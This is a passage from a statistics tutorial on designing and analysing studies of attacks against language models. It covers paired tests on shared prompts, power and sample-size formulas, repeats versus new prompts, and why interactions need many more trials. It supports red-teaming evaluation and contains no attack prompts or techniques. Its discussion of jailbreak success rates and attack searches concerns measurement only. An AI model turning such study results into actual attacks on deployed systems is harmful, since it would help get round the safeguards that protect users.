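P = 2 · Σ C(m, k) / 2^m, for k from 0 to the smaller of b and c,

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of m. (If b = c, P is 1.) The mid-p version subtracts the probability of the observed split, C(m, b)/2^m, from this P value. In other words, it counts only half of the observed result as being at least as extreme as itself. A fourth version, the continuity correction, subtracts 1 from the absolute difference between b and c before dividing by √(b + c).

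| Version | 30 against 14 | 7 against 1 | 4 against 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 1.6% | 3.4% | 4.6% |
| Continuity-corrected | 2.4% | 7.7% | 13.4% |
| Exact binomial | 2.3% | 7.0% | 12.5% |
| Mid-p | 1.6% | 3.9% | 6.3% |

All four versions find the difference between A2 and B2 significant at the 5% level. For the split of 7 against 1, which comes from a medical study of 21 children, whether the difference is significant depends on the version. For a split of 4 against 0, the chi-squared version reports a significant difference, even though four fair coins all land on the same side one time in eight.

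Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how often each version of the test finds a difference when there is none. They covered 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs, adding up the probabilities of all possible tables instead of simulating. The chi-squared version's error rate exceeded the nominal 5% in 29% of scenarios, but never went above 5.37%. This version gives badly misleading results when the discordant pairs split 4 to 0, for example, but such splits are rare enough that its overall error rate stays close to 5%.

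The exact version's false-positive rate is guaranteed not to exceed 5%. It averaged 2.0% and never went above 3.7%, so the test has less power to detect real differences. The continuity-corrected version performed similarly but slightly worse. The mid-p version has no such guarantee, but its rate stayed below 5% in every scenario, and it had almost as much power as the chi-squared version.

Textbooks traditionally recommend the exact test for small samples, often defined as fewer than 25 discordant pairs, and the chi-squared test for larger ones. Fagerland and colleagues instead recommend the mid-p version for any sample size, or the chi-squared version if slightly too many false positives are acceptable. They advise against ever using the exact or continuity-corrected versions. *TRIAGE*, a review of methods for assessing medical AI models, also describes mid-p as often preferred for small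 to moderate samples.

Mid-p is a sensible default for attack studies too, since well-defended models produce few discordant pairs even when tested on many prompts. The exact test is still defensible when a team needs a strict guarantee against false positives, for example before publicly calling a rival's model less safe. The team should choose between the two tests before seeing the results, because switching from exact to mid-p afterwards can lower a p-value from 7.0% to 3.9%. The number of prompts needed depends on the expected number of discordant pairs, which the team should estimate when planning the study.

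### An interval for the difference

A P value of 1.6% doesn't show how large the difference might be. Each prompt contributes a difference of 1, 0 or −1, and the variance of these values can be written in terms of the discordant counts. The 95% interval is

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 · √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

For A2 and B2, the standard error is √42.72/200, or 3.3 points, as before. The paired interval runs from 1.6 to 14.4 points, and the unpaired interval from −1.4 to 17.4. A2 is probably the weaker variant under this template, but the gap could plausibly be as small as two points or as large as fourteen.

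Readers can't calculate the paired interval from two success rates alone. With 80 successes on A2 and 64 on B2, the number of discordant pairs could be anything from 16, if every prompt that broke B2 also broke A2, to 144, if no prompt broke both. McNemar's z would then be anywhere between 4.0 and 1.3, and P between less than 0.01% and 18%. Publishing the four counts solves the problem. Miller recommends reporting the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation between the two models' scores. If a paper gives the correlation and each model's own standard error, a reader can recover the paired one:

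SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 · SE_A · SE_B · correlation).

This interval has the same weakness as the Wald interval for a single rate. If 50 prompts fail on both variants, there are no discordant pairs and the interval runs from 0 to 0, although either variant could still be the weaker one by up to 7 points. (That limit comes from treating each kind of discordant pair as an event with no occurrences in 50 trials.)

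Bowyer and colleagues also tested paired intervals by simulation, using the same sample sizes and uniformly distributed success rates as for single models. For each prompt, they drew two correlated, normally distributed scores, one per model, and counted a positive score as a success. They chose the correlation at random, mostly from positive values because prompt difficulty tends to affect both models in the same way.

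None of the non-Bayesian intervals, including the paired interval above and the bootstrap, contained the true difference often enough in small samples. Bowyer and colleagues propose a Bayesian interval based on the same model of correlated scores. As in their method for clustered data, they weight 10,000 draws from a prior, but each draw now consists of two success rates and a correlation, which together determine the probabilities of the table's four cells. Each draw's weight is the product of these four probabilities, each raised to the power of its cell's count. The interval spans the middle 95% of the weighted differences between the two rates.

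The weighted draws also give the probability that one model's true rate is higher than the other's. Many readers mistake a P value for this probability.

The simulated data again suited the Bayesian method, so Bowyer and colleagues repeated the test with other distributions of success rates. The Bayesian interval's coverage approached the intended level at least as quickly as the standard paired interval's. In further runs with fixed rates, the two intervals performed almost identically when both models had the same rate, but the Bayesian one was clearly more reliable when the rates were 3 or 8 percentage points apart. These checks varied the success rates but not the assumed form of the correlation, so they provide little evidence about models that disagree in some other pattern.

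The simple formula is probably good enough for comparing A2 and B2, which have 200 prompts and 44 discordant pairs. For a pilot with 30 prompts, the Bayesian interval is the better choice. Bowyer and colleagues also consider it reasonable to use an easier version that ignores the pairing and draws each model's rate from its own Beta distribution, though it usually did somewhat worse than the paired version in their checks.

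### Several responses to each prompt

McNemar's test takes one outcome per prompt and model. If the team collects ten responses to each prompt from A2 and ten from B2, it can't match them in order and count them as 2,000 pairs, because A2's third response has no special connection with B2's third and the ten pairs from one prompt are not independent. At temperature zero, where a model's ten responses to a prompt would be nearly identical, this would make every count in the table about ten times as large and raise McNemar's statistic from 5.82 to about 58 without adding any information.

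The solution is to reduce each prompt to one number, the difference between the two models' success rates. If the attack succeeds in 7 of A2's 10 responses and 4 of B2's 10, the difference is 0.3. The standard error of the average difference is the standard deviation of the 200 differences divided by √200. Repeats make each prompt's difference less random, but the number of prompts remains 200.

A permutation test avoids the normal approximation. If the two variants are equally vulnerable on every prompt, the labels A2 and B2 are interchangeable, and swapping them on one prompt only reverses the sign of that prompt's difference. The test randomly reverses or keeps the sign of each prompt's difference, recalculates the average, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of these averages at least as far from zero as the observed one. When the labels swap on a prompt, all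 ten of a variant's responses to it must move together. With one response per prompt, the procedure reproduces the exact version of McNemar's test, because prompts where the variants agree have a difference of zero and don't affect the result.

The ranking of two models, like that of two attacks, can depend on the number of attempts per prompt. In a hypothetical example adapted from Wang, every prompt succeeds against model A on 10% of attempts, while half the prompts always succeed against model B and the other half never do. With one attempt per prompt, the average success rate is 10% against A and 50% against B. As attempts increase, the share of prompts that succeed at least once approaches 100% against A but stays at 50% against B.

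### Related prompts

All of these tests treat the prompts as independent. Suppose 20 of the 200 prompts are rewordings of one phishing request, and 16 of the 30 prompts that broke only A2 are among them. Of the other 180 prompts, 14 broke only A2 and 14 broke only the other variant. McNemar's statistic is still 5.82, but the entire difference between the variants comes from a single request.

The standard error of a difference can be clustered by group of related prompts, just as it was for single rates. Here, clustering raises it from 3.3 to 7.7 points, and the interval runs from about −7 to 23 points. A permutation test that reverses the signs of the differences for all 20 phishing prompts together gives a P value of 57% instead of about 2%. When bootstrapping, the team should likewise resample whole groups and keep both variants' outcomes for each prompt.

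### More than two models

Cochran's Q test extends McNemar's test to k models that receive the same prompts, again with one outcome each. Its null hypothesis is that all k models have the same success rate. If S_j is the number of successes on model j, S̄ the average of these totals and R_i the number of models that prompt i broke, the statistic is

Q = k(k − 1) · Σ_j (S_j − S̄)² / Σ_i R_i(k − R_i).

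Cochran's Q roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, where k is the number of models. A prompt that breaks every model or none adds zero to the denominator of Q, just as concordant pairs drop out of McNemar's test. With k = 2, the formula reduces to McNemar's statistic, (b − c)²/(b + c), where b is the number of prompts that break only the first model and c is the number that break only the second.

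Suppose a third variant, C2, has 60 successes on the same prompts, and 62 prompts succeed against one or two of the three variants. The totals of 80, 64 and 60 average 68, and their squared deviations sum to 224. Q is then 6 × 224/124, or 10.8. With two degrees of freedom, P is about 0.4%.

This shows that the three rates are unlikely to be equal, but not which of them differ. To find which differ, the team has to compare pairs of variants with McNemar's test and correct for the number of comparisons, which is 66 for all twelve variants. The chi-squared approximation assumes that results are about equally correlated for every pair of models, which is doubtful when some models belong to the same family. A permutation test that shuffles the model labels within each prompt doesn't need this approximation.

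### Matching a variant with its parent

Testing A2 and B2 on the same prompts gives a more precise estimate of the difference between their attack success rates, but it doesn't show what causes that difference. The two variants come from different developers and may differ in size, training data, safety training and much else. Even 20,000 shared prompts would only measure the combined effect of these factors more precisely.

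To find out what a particular training change did, the team must also match the models by comparing the changed variant with its parent, the exact version from which the training started. Bowyer and colleagues mention comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of responses guide further training.

If A3 is a safety fine-tune of A2, the team would send both the same prompts in the same template, with the same system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), sampling settings and judge. The fine-tuning is then the only systematic difference. Comparing A3 with B2 would mix the effect of the fine-tuning with every other difference between the families. Comparing A3 with A2 on separate random sets of prompts would still estimate the effect of the fine-tuning, but less precisely.

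Even a perfectly matched comparison with the parent shows the effect of the whole training run, including any effect of additional training itself. To isolate the effect of the safety examples, the team could train a second variant from A2 for the same number of steps on neutral data and compare the two variants.

Wang compared two training runs from the same starting version on 500 software tasks from SWE-bench Verified. An unpaired analysis showed no meaningful difference between the runs. Pairing the tasks gave z = 1.7, and averaging each task's results over five consecutive saved versions of each run raised z to 3.5. The same tasks were hard for both runs, so pairing removed most of the variation between tasks. The remaining variation came mainly from randomness in the answers, which averaging reduces. The same may hold for a parent model and its fine-tune, unless fine-tuning changes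 which requests the model refuses.

A significant difference between A3 and A2 is evidence about those two models, but another run of the same fine-tune could give a different result. Wang also compared models whose training differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. If seeds had no effect, about 5% of such pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level, but more did on one benchmark, nq. To claim that the training method makes A2 safer, and not just that A3 is safer than A2, the team would have to repeat the fine-tune from the same parent with several seeds.

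## How many prompts, and how many repeats of each, does a main effect need?

The team found a significant gap of 8 points between A2 and B2 on 200 shared prompts, but it was somewhat lucky to do so. If the true gap is 8 points, an experiment of that size reaches significance only about two times in three. The team could have calculated this beforehand, and could also have worked out whether to spend its money on more prompts or on more responses to each.

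### The inputs

The calculation needs a significance level (usually 5%), a power (usually 80%), the smallest effect of interest (δ) and a variance. Choosing δ is a judgment about what matters. If a developer would adopt a safety fine-tune only if it lowers the attack success rate by at least 8 points, δ is 8 points. It should not be the difference observed in a small pilot, because if the pilot overstates the effect by chance, the study will be too small.

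The variance is hard to determine because it depends on outcomes nobody has seen yet, so the team has to estimate it from a pilot or from earlier results on similar models.

### Where 2.8 standard errors come from

Let σ_D² be the variance of the difference between two variants' outcomes on one prompt. Over n shared prompts, the average difference has a standard error of σ_D/√n. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, the average difference is statistically significant when it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.

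Suppose the true difference is exactly 1.96 standard errors. The estimate then falls above the threshold half the time and below it half the time, so the power is only 50%. For 80% power, the true difference has to lie further out. In a normal distribution, 80% of the values lie above a point 0.84 standard deviations below the mean, so the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold. The total is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors:

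δ = 2.80 · σ_D/√n, or n = 7.85 · σ_D²/δ².

The first version gives the minimum detectable effect for a fixed number of prompts, and the second gives the number of prompts needed to detect a chosen effect. Because δ is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many prompts. Raising the power to 90% replaces 0.84 with 1.28 and takes about a third more prompts.

A stricter significance level requires more prompts. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined 40 comparisons between language models on public benchmarks. Dividing the 5% significance level by 40, the simplest correction for that many tests, multiplies the required number of prompts by 2.11.

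An experiment whose result just reaches significance is about half as large as it needs to be for 80% power to detect an effect of that size, since (1.96/2.80)² is 0.49. In one of Kotawala's comparisons, two models differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions, with a P value of 4.9%. Detecting a gap of that size with 80% power would take roughly 20,000 questions.

### The formula for McNemar's test

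For 0/1 outcomes on shared prompts, the variance is d − δ², where d is the share of discordant pairs, or simply d if there is no true difference. McNemar's test sets its threshold with d, while the estimate actually scatters according to d − δ². Putting each in its place gives

n = [1.96 · √d + 0.84 · √(d − δ²)]² / δ².

A2 and B2 had a discordant share of 22% and a difference of 8 points. For these values, the formula gives 268 shared prompts, and the simpler formula, 7.85 · (d − δ²)/δ², gives 262.

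Without pairing, the variance is 0.458, and the simple formula gives 562 prompts for each variant. Separate prompt sets would therefore need 1,124 requests in total, compared with 268 when both variants get the same prompts.

| Discordant share | Prompts for an 8-point difference | Prompts for a 4-point difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 121 | 489 |
| 22% | 268 | 1,077 |
| 40% | 489 | 1,960 |

The number of prompts needed depends heavily on the discordant share, which the two expected success rates don't determine. If A2 and B2 succeeded on prompts independently, 46% of pairs would be discordant and the formula would give 567 prompts, so pairing would not reduce the number needed. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), a paper on underpowered experiments in language processing, sets up the same calculation with the agreement rate, 1 − d.

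Some teams will have a correlation between the two models' outcomes instead of a discordant share. A difference contains noise from both models, so Kotawala warns against taking a formula with only one model's variance and multiplying it by 1 minus the correlation. For rates of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, this shortcut gives 515 prompts, when the correct number is 1,028.

The formula seems to work on real data. Kotawala took three pairs of models with gaps of 6 to 10 points, drew 1,000 samples of the prescribed size from each pair's benchmark results, and ran McNemar's test on every sample. Between 80% and 83% of the tests were significant. Across the 40 comparisons, the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one, almost the same ratio as in the invented example.

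When attacks rarely succeed, there are few discordant pairs, but the differences of interest are also small. To detect a fine-tune that halves a 4% success rate, with 4% of pairs discordant, a team needs about 780 prompts. The result would depend entirely on how the roughly 31 discordant pairs split.

The same calculation works for the template's main effect over all twelve variants. For each prompt, the team subtracts the plain outcome from the template outcome on each variant and averages the twelve changes. The variance of this average replaces σ_D². It is usually much smaller than the variance for a single variant because random variation in the responses partly cancels out. The result describes only these twelve variants, and adding prompts is not enough to support a claim about models in general.

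### Noise between prompts and noise within them

Part of the variance comes from the choice of prompts and part from the random draw of each response. Repeating each prompt reduces only the second part. For a single success rate, the first part is the variation in difficulty between prompts. In a paired comparison, shared difficulty cancels out, so the first part is how much the gap between the two variants' success probabilities varies from prompt to prompt. For example, a prompt that succeeds 90% of the time on both variants has a gap of zero.

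Miller writes this remaining variance as ω². If σ_A² and σ_B² are the average variances of a single response around its prompt's success probability, and the two models give K_A and K_B responses per prompt, the required number of prompts is

n = 7.85 · (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ².

His example has 198 questions, σ_A² = σ_B² = 1/6 and ω² = 1/9. Raising the number of responses per question from 1 to 10 for both models cuts the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. However, the 1/9 repeats an error from his covariance example. The correlation of 0.5 that he assumes gives ω² = 1/12, and the minimum detectable effect then falls from 12.9 to 6.8 points. With unlimited repeats it would still be 5.7 points.

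Miller also suggests that new tests have at least 1,000 questions, a figure that comes from the same formula with a 3-point difference and sampling noise set to zero. With one sampled response per question and the variances from his other example, the formula gives nearly 3,900 questions.

### New prompts or more repeats

With ten responses to each of 198 questions, there are 1,980 responses per model and the minimum detectable effect is 7.5 points. Using Miller's numbers, one response to each of 1,980 different questions would reduce it to 4.2 points.

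This holds in general. Suppose both variants give K responses to each prompt, and write σ² for σ_A² + σ_B². With a fixed number of trials per variant, T = nK, the variance of the average difference is

(ω² + σ²/K)/n = (Kω² + σ²)/T.

This grows with K unless ω² is zero, so the best design is one response to each prompt. Repeats reduce only the sampling noise, while new prompts reduce both kinds of noise.

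For A2 and B2, suppose a pilot finds ω² = 0.07 and σ² = 0.14, which add up to roughly the variance in the earlier table. With 1,000 responses from each variant, the options are:

| Prompts | Responses per prompt | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.1 points |
| 500 | 2 | 4.7 points |
| 200 | 5 | 6.2 points |
| 100 | 10 | 8.1 points |

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found the same on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With the same number of model calls, asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a design that added new questions first and, when those ran out, different wordings of the instructions. Even if the repeats added no information, that would explain a factor of at most √3, or about 1.7, so some of the gain at the upper end must come from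 the different wordings.

A new prompt has this advantage over a repeat only if it is more than a variant of a prompt already in the set. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) compares ways of choosing 100 mathematics problems generated from templates. The standard deviation of the result was 2.6 points with one problem from each of 100 templates and 9.1 points with ten problems from each of ten templates. In the second design, the extra problems behaved much like repeats. An attack study that turns 20 harmful requests into 200 by rewording them has the same weakness.

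### When prompts are expensive

Writing a harmful request, checking that it violates the policy and removing near-duplicates can take a person several minutes, while a response costs a few cents. Let c_p be the cost of one more prompt and c_t the cost of one more response from each variant in the comparison, including judging. The total cost is n(c_p + K · c_t). Multiplying it by the variance removes n:

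(ω² + σ²/K)(c_p + K · c_t) = ω²c_p + σ²c_t + K · ω²c_t + σ²c_p/K.

Only the last two terms depend on K. One rises with K and the other falls, and their sum is smallest where the derivative, ω²c_t − σ²c_p/K², is zero:

K = √[(σ²/ω²) · (c_p/c_t)].

In the example, σ²/ω² is 2. If a prompt costs $5 and a pair of judged responses costs 10 cents, K is √(2 × 50) = 10. A budget of $1,200 then pays for 200 prompts with ten responses from each variant, and the minimum detectable effect is 5.7 points. With one response from each variant, the same budget pays for 235 prompts, but the minimum detectable effect rises to 8.4 points. The exact choice of K matters little, because K = 5 and K = 20 would both give 5.9 points.

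The full running example needs fewer repeats because each extra round of responses covers all 24 cells and costs $1.20. If the variance ratio is still 2, K falls to about 3. When a team takes its prompts from a large public collection, c_p is close to zero, and there is no reason to repeat any prompt until the team has used them all.

The number of repeats can vary across prompts. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) divided 1,100 responses per model configuration between coding tasks and repeated runs. Its method gave narrower average intervals than uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. For attacks, running a small pilot and giving more repeats to prompts with mixed outcomes can miss prompts that only look stable, because a prompt that succeeds 20% of the time has about an even chance of failing three times in a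 row. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a result that an allocation based on a small pilot can be less efficient than an even split, so an even split is the safer default unless the pilot is large.

### Estimating the two variances

A pilot needs at least two responses per prompt to separate ω² from σ². With one response each, the estimates of the total variance and the standard error are still correct, but you can't tell how much of the variance repeats would remove. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) makes a related criticism of studies that treat a single output as representative of a prompt, because they can mistake sampling noise for an effect of the prompt's wording.

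To estimate σ², the team calculates the variance of the K responses to each prompt, dividing by K − 1, then averages these variances over prompts for each variant and adds the two averages. To estimate ω², the team calculates the variance of the per-prompt gaps from the averaged responses and subtracts σ²/K, which that variance includes. Without the subtraction, five responses per prompt would give 0.098 in the example instead of 0.07. Wang found a much larger error on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. With five responses per question, the uncorrected estimate was off by about 70% even with 2,000 resampled questions.

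A pilot can also use more model calls than it saves. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, one pilot took 2,560 calls, while a complete evaluation of 100 problems took 1,600. A pilot that large only makes sense if its estimates are reused in many later evaluations.

### What the noise looks like on capability tests

Wang's measurements offer a starting point for teams without a pilot. They first appeared in December 2025, and Wang has since revised them. His rule of thumb, that the variance of a paired difference is about p(1 − p), turns the sample-size formula into

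n ≈ 7.85 · p(1 − p)/δ².

For a success rate of 36% and a difference of 8 points, this gives 283 prompts, close to the 268 from the discordant share.

Wang explains the rule with a simple model in which two equally good language models have the same success probability on each question. These probabilities follow a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution across questions, which puts most of them near 0% or 100%. The variance of the difference is then exactly p(1 − p), and all of it is sampling noise. Real models' success probabilities differ on individual questions, so ω² isn't zero, but Wang found that sampling noise was usually the larger part of the variance at temperatures from 0.7 to 1. At a temperature of 0.2, ω² was the larger part on a coding test called CRUXEval, while the total stayed about the same. Lowering the temperature had mostly moved the noise from the responses to the questions, where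 repeats can't reduce it.

His HumanEval example assumes models that solve about half of the benchmark's 164 coding problems. The last column below adds the difference each analysis would detect with 80% power, calculated from unrounded standard errors where possible.

| Analysis | Standard error | Difference for P < 5% | Difference for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 points | 11 points | 15 points |
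| Unpaired, averaged over many responses | 4 points | 8 points | 11 points |
| Paired | 4 points | 8 points | 11 points |
| Paired, averaged over many responses | 1–2 points | 2–4 points | 3–6 points |

Pairing and averaging do much more together than separately, because either one alone leaves a large source of noise in place.

Repeats are still useful when new prompts aren't available. HumanEval has a fixed set of problems, so a team using it can gain precision only by repeating them. With enough repeats, though, even trivial differences become statistically significant, as in Wang's example of two models with success probabilities of 60% and 61% on every question. This is another reason to fix the smallest effect of interest in advance.

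### Do these values hold for attacks?

All of Wang's data come from tests of whether answers are correct, and he leaves open whether the findings apply to other evaluations. Before applying them to attacks, a team should check how often the same prompt gives different outcomes on the same variant, which determines σ², and to what extent the same prompts succeed against different variants, which affects ω². Both may change with the temperature and the attack.

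Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, provides some evidence on the first point. He sent 876 harmful requests, without any attack template, to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and collected 20 responses to each request across four temperatures. Another language model labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label, so most requests received the same label every time.

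Three of the models refused about 80% of the time. At that rate, Wang's Beta distribution predicts that about a third of requests would get mixed results in five responses. Larsen found mixed results for only 13% to 24% of requests to these models at temperature 1.0, even though his three labels allow more kinds of change than success or failure. Sampling noise for these models was therefore probably smaller than Wang's rule implies, and repeats would help less. The fourth model refused more often, and its labels changed slightly more than the Beta distribution predicts. The comparison is rough because the refusal rates combine all four temperatures, and because requests inside a jailbreak template may be closer to the boundary between refusal and compliance than plain requests are.

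The instability also varied widely by type of request. By one measure, 89% of copyright requests were unstable, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. A pilot whose mix of requests differs from the main experiment's would therefore give the wrong value of σ².

### Attacks that work only some of the time

*The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) opens with a motivating example, not one of its own measurements, in which an attack with a published success rate of 80% works in only 5 of 10 attempts. The two numbers are less contradictory than they look, because the 80% is a share of requests on a closed commercial model, while the 5 of 10 are repeats of one jailbreak prompt on an open model. Ten attempts are also too few for a precise estimate, since the 95% Wilson interval for 5 successes runs from 24% to 76%.

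If an attack has an 80% success rate, a design with one response per prompt can't show whether it always works on 80% of requests and never on the rest, or works 80% of the time on every request. One response to each is therefore not enough to conclude that the attack "works" on request 17 and "fails" on request 18. The design still gives an unbiased estimate of the average success rate, so it is the most efficient choice for a main effect when prompts are easy to obtain.

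The average is only unbiased if the recorded response played no part in choosing the prompt. Many attacks search through candidate prompts and stop at the first success. Suppose a search tries candidates that each work half the time and keeps the one that happened to succeed. If the team counts that success, its rate on these requests is 100%, but new responses to the same prompts would succeed only 50% of the time. The team should therefore freeze the prompts after the search and collect new responses for the comparison. (If the question is whether an attacker can succeed at least once during a search, the original success does count.)

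Monteuuis and colleagues mostly measured the randomness of the judge. Across 11 combinations of attack, model and judge, requiring ten harmful verdicts out of ten instead of just one lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 points. The drop disappeared when the judge's temperature was set to zero. They call the single-verdict rates inflated, but ten out of ten is a much stricter standard. A prompt with a 95% chance of a harmful verdict each time would meet it only 60% of the time. In a sample-size calculation, a random judge adds to σ², and setting its temperature to zero removes this noise more efficiently than collecting extra responses does.

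Repeats are essential for studying rare successes. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2 once each, and a judge based on Qwen3 counted no successes. When they collected 100 responses to each request, the same judge found at least one success for half of the requests. Some of these may be false alarms, since the judge had 100 chances per request to make one. Finding no successes in the first 50 responses was still compatible with an average success rate of several percent, but only the repeats could show how many different requests might eventually succeed if an attacker kept trying.

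## Why does an interaction need so many more trials than a main effect?

In the first invented example, the template raised the success rate from 10% to 30% on A1 and from 10% to 20% on B1. With 200 independent trials in each of the four cells, the main effect of 15 points has a 95% interval from 9.9 to 20.1, while the interaction of 10 points has one twice as wide, from −0.3 to 20.3. The same 800 trials are clear evidence that the template raises the success rate on average, but not that it works better on A1 than on B1.

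The statistician Andrew Gelman gives a rule of thumb in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. The 16 is the product of two factors of four, one from arithmetic and the other from an assumption about how large interactions usually are.

### The two factors of four

Suppose a team divides N independent trials equally among four cells, one for each combination of two variants and two attack conditions. Each trial has variance σ² = p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, and for simplicity we assume σ² is the same in every cell.

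The main effect of the template is the success rate over the N/2 template trials minus the rate over the N/2 plain ones. Its variance is

σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N,

so its standard error is 2σ/√N. The interaction is

(A with template − A plain) − (B with template − B plain).

Each of these four rates comes from only N/4 trials, and their variances add whether a rate is added or subtracted. The variance of the interaction is therefore 4 × σ²/(N/4) = 16σ²/N, and its standard error is 4σ/√N, twice that of the main effect. Halving a standard error takes four times as many trials, so an interaction of the same size as the main effect needs four times the trials.

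Gelman then supposes that the interaction is half as large as the main effect. The required number of trials is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so halving the effect multiplies the number of trials by another factor of four.

For success rates near 30%, σ² is 0.21. An average effect of 10 points then needs 7.85 × 4 × 0.21/0.10², or about 660 trials in all, for 80% power at the 5% level. How many the interaction needs depends on how the two variants' effects are spread around that average:

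| Effect on A | Effect on B | Interaction | Trials for the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 points | 12.5 points | 5 points | 10,550 |
| 5 points | 15 points | 10 points | 2,640 |
| 0 points | 20 points | 20 points | 660 |

Medical researchers have long used the same ratios. *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* (Montgomery, Peters and Little, 2003) considers trials in which patients receive one treatment, another, both or neither. With 90% power at a 1% significance level, detecting a main effect of 0.3 standard deviations takes 664 patients. Detecting an interaction of 0.6 standard deviations also takes 664, one of 0.3 takes 2,656, and one of 0.15 takes 10,624. The stricter requirements change the sample sizes but not the factors of 4 and 16.

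Their example, a trial of two aids for patients deciding about blood pressure treatment, shows the doubled standard error in real data. The 95% intervals for the two main effects were each 7.2 points wide on a scale of decisional conflict, and the interval for the interaction was 14 points wide.

The factor of four is a minimum, because it assumes equal cells. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives the variance of the interaction as the sum of each cell's variance divided by its number of trials, so one small cell can make the whole estimate imprecise. *Utilising high-dimensional data in randomised clinical trials* (2023) gives the factor for unequal shares. If a share r of the trials goes to one variant and the rest to the other, an interaction as large as the main effect needs 1/(r(1 − r)) times as many trials as the main effect does. This is 4 for equal shares and about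 11 when one variant gets 10% of the trials. A team attacking language models can usually run the same number of trials in every cell, unlike clinical researchers, who often can't choose how many patients belong to each group.

### A study sized for the main effect

If a study has 80% power for the main effect, the true main effect is 2.8 standard errors from zero. An interaction half as large, with twice the standard error, is 2.8/4 = 0.7 standard errors from zero. Its estimate has to be more than 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, which happens about 10% of the time.

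Gelman points out that when a study has only a 10% chance of finding the interaction, the significant results are themselves misleading. When he simulated a million such estimates, the significant ones averaged 2.4 standard errors, over three times the true value of 0.7, because only an exaggerated estimate can reach significance in a study this small.

In the attack example, 660 trials give the interaction a standard error of 7.1 points, so an estimate is significant only if it is beyond 14 points in either direction. If the true interaction is 5 points, the significant estimates in the right direction average about 17. A team that gets one would typically report that the template's advantage is about 17 points larger on B than on A, when the true difference is 5. Roughly one significant result in 28 would have the wrong sign, making A look more affected by the template than B.

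An interaction as large as the main effect is easier to detect, but power is still only 29%, and the significant estimates average 1.8 times the true value.

Researchers run into this problem when they calculate the sample size for the main effect and then also report effects that they would expect to be smaller, which *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation* (2026) notes they often do. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* reviewed 159 studies from influential psychology journals and found a median power of 18% for interactions of a typical size. Nobody seems to have calculated the same figure for attack studies, but many of them compare a large number of models with only one or two hundred prompts per cell.

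A replication of the same size helps little because it has the same 10% power. If a larger replication is sized to detect the first study's 17-point estimate, the formula gives about 910 trials, but detecting the true 5-point effect takes over 10,000.

### One variant among twelve

Most attack studies compare more than two variants. The running example has twelve, and the team may want to know whether the template works unusually well on one of them, say D3. D3's deviation measures this. It is the template's effect on D3 minus its average effect on all twelve variants.

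Let v be the variance of the estimated effect on one variant, and M the number of variants. With independent trials, the average effect has variance v/M. D3's own effect is part of that average, so the two are correlated, with covariance v/M. The variance of the deviation is

v + v/M − 2v/M = v(M − 1)/M,

which is M − 1 times the variance of the average effect. All the trials contribute to the average effect, but only D3's own trials say much about D3.

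With twelve variants, detecting a deviation as large as the average effect therefore takes 11 times as many trials as detecting the average effect itself, and detecting a deviation half that size takes 44 times as many. To detect an average effect of 10 points, the team needs 660 trials spread over 24 cells, or about 28 per cell. To detect that the effect on D3 is 5 points above average, the team needs about 29,000 trials, or 1,200 per cell. With the planned 200 independent trials per cell, the minimum detectable effect is 3.7 points for the average and 12.3 points for a single variant's deviation.

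These numbers apply if the team named D3 before seeing the data. If it tests all twelve deviations and divides the significance level by 12, the requirement rises by 75%, to about 77 times the trials for the average effect. A team that picks the most extreme variant and tests only that one has in effect still made all twelve tests, because it compared all the variants to choose it.

For M = 2 the factor M − 1 is 1, which is consistent with the factor of four because the deviation is then half the difference between the two variants' effects. The deviation has half the standard error of the difference, so it is as precise as the main effect, but it is also half as large as the difference.

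### Testing whether the effects differ at all

The team can also ask whether the template's effect varies across the twelve variants, without asking where. If e_j is the estimated effect on variant j and ē the average of the twelve, the statistic is

Q = Σ_j (e_j − ē)² / v.

If all the true effects are equal, Q roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom. For twelve variants, Q is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds 19.7. The power depends on the sum of the squared true deviations divided by v. For 80% power, this quantity has to reach about 16.8, compared with 7.85 for a test of one effect named in advance.

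The number of trials the overall test needs depends on how many variants deviate. If the effect is 5 points above average on six variants and 5 points below on the other six, every variant adds to the evidence, and the test needs about 5,650 trials, 8.6 times as many as a test of the average effect. If only D3 differs from the rest by 5 points and the other eleven effects are equal, the overall test needs about 62,000 trials, more than twice as many as a test aimed at D3.

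The overall test suits a team that expects differences but has no particular variant in mind. Like Cochran's Q, it doesn't identify which variants differ.

### Coding and the claim of equal power

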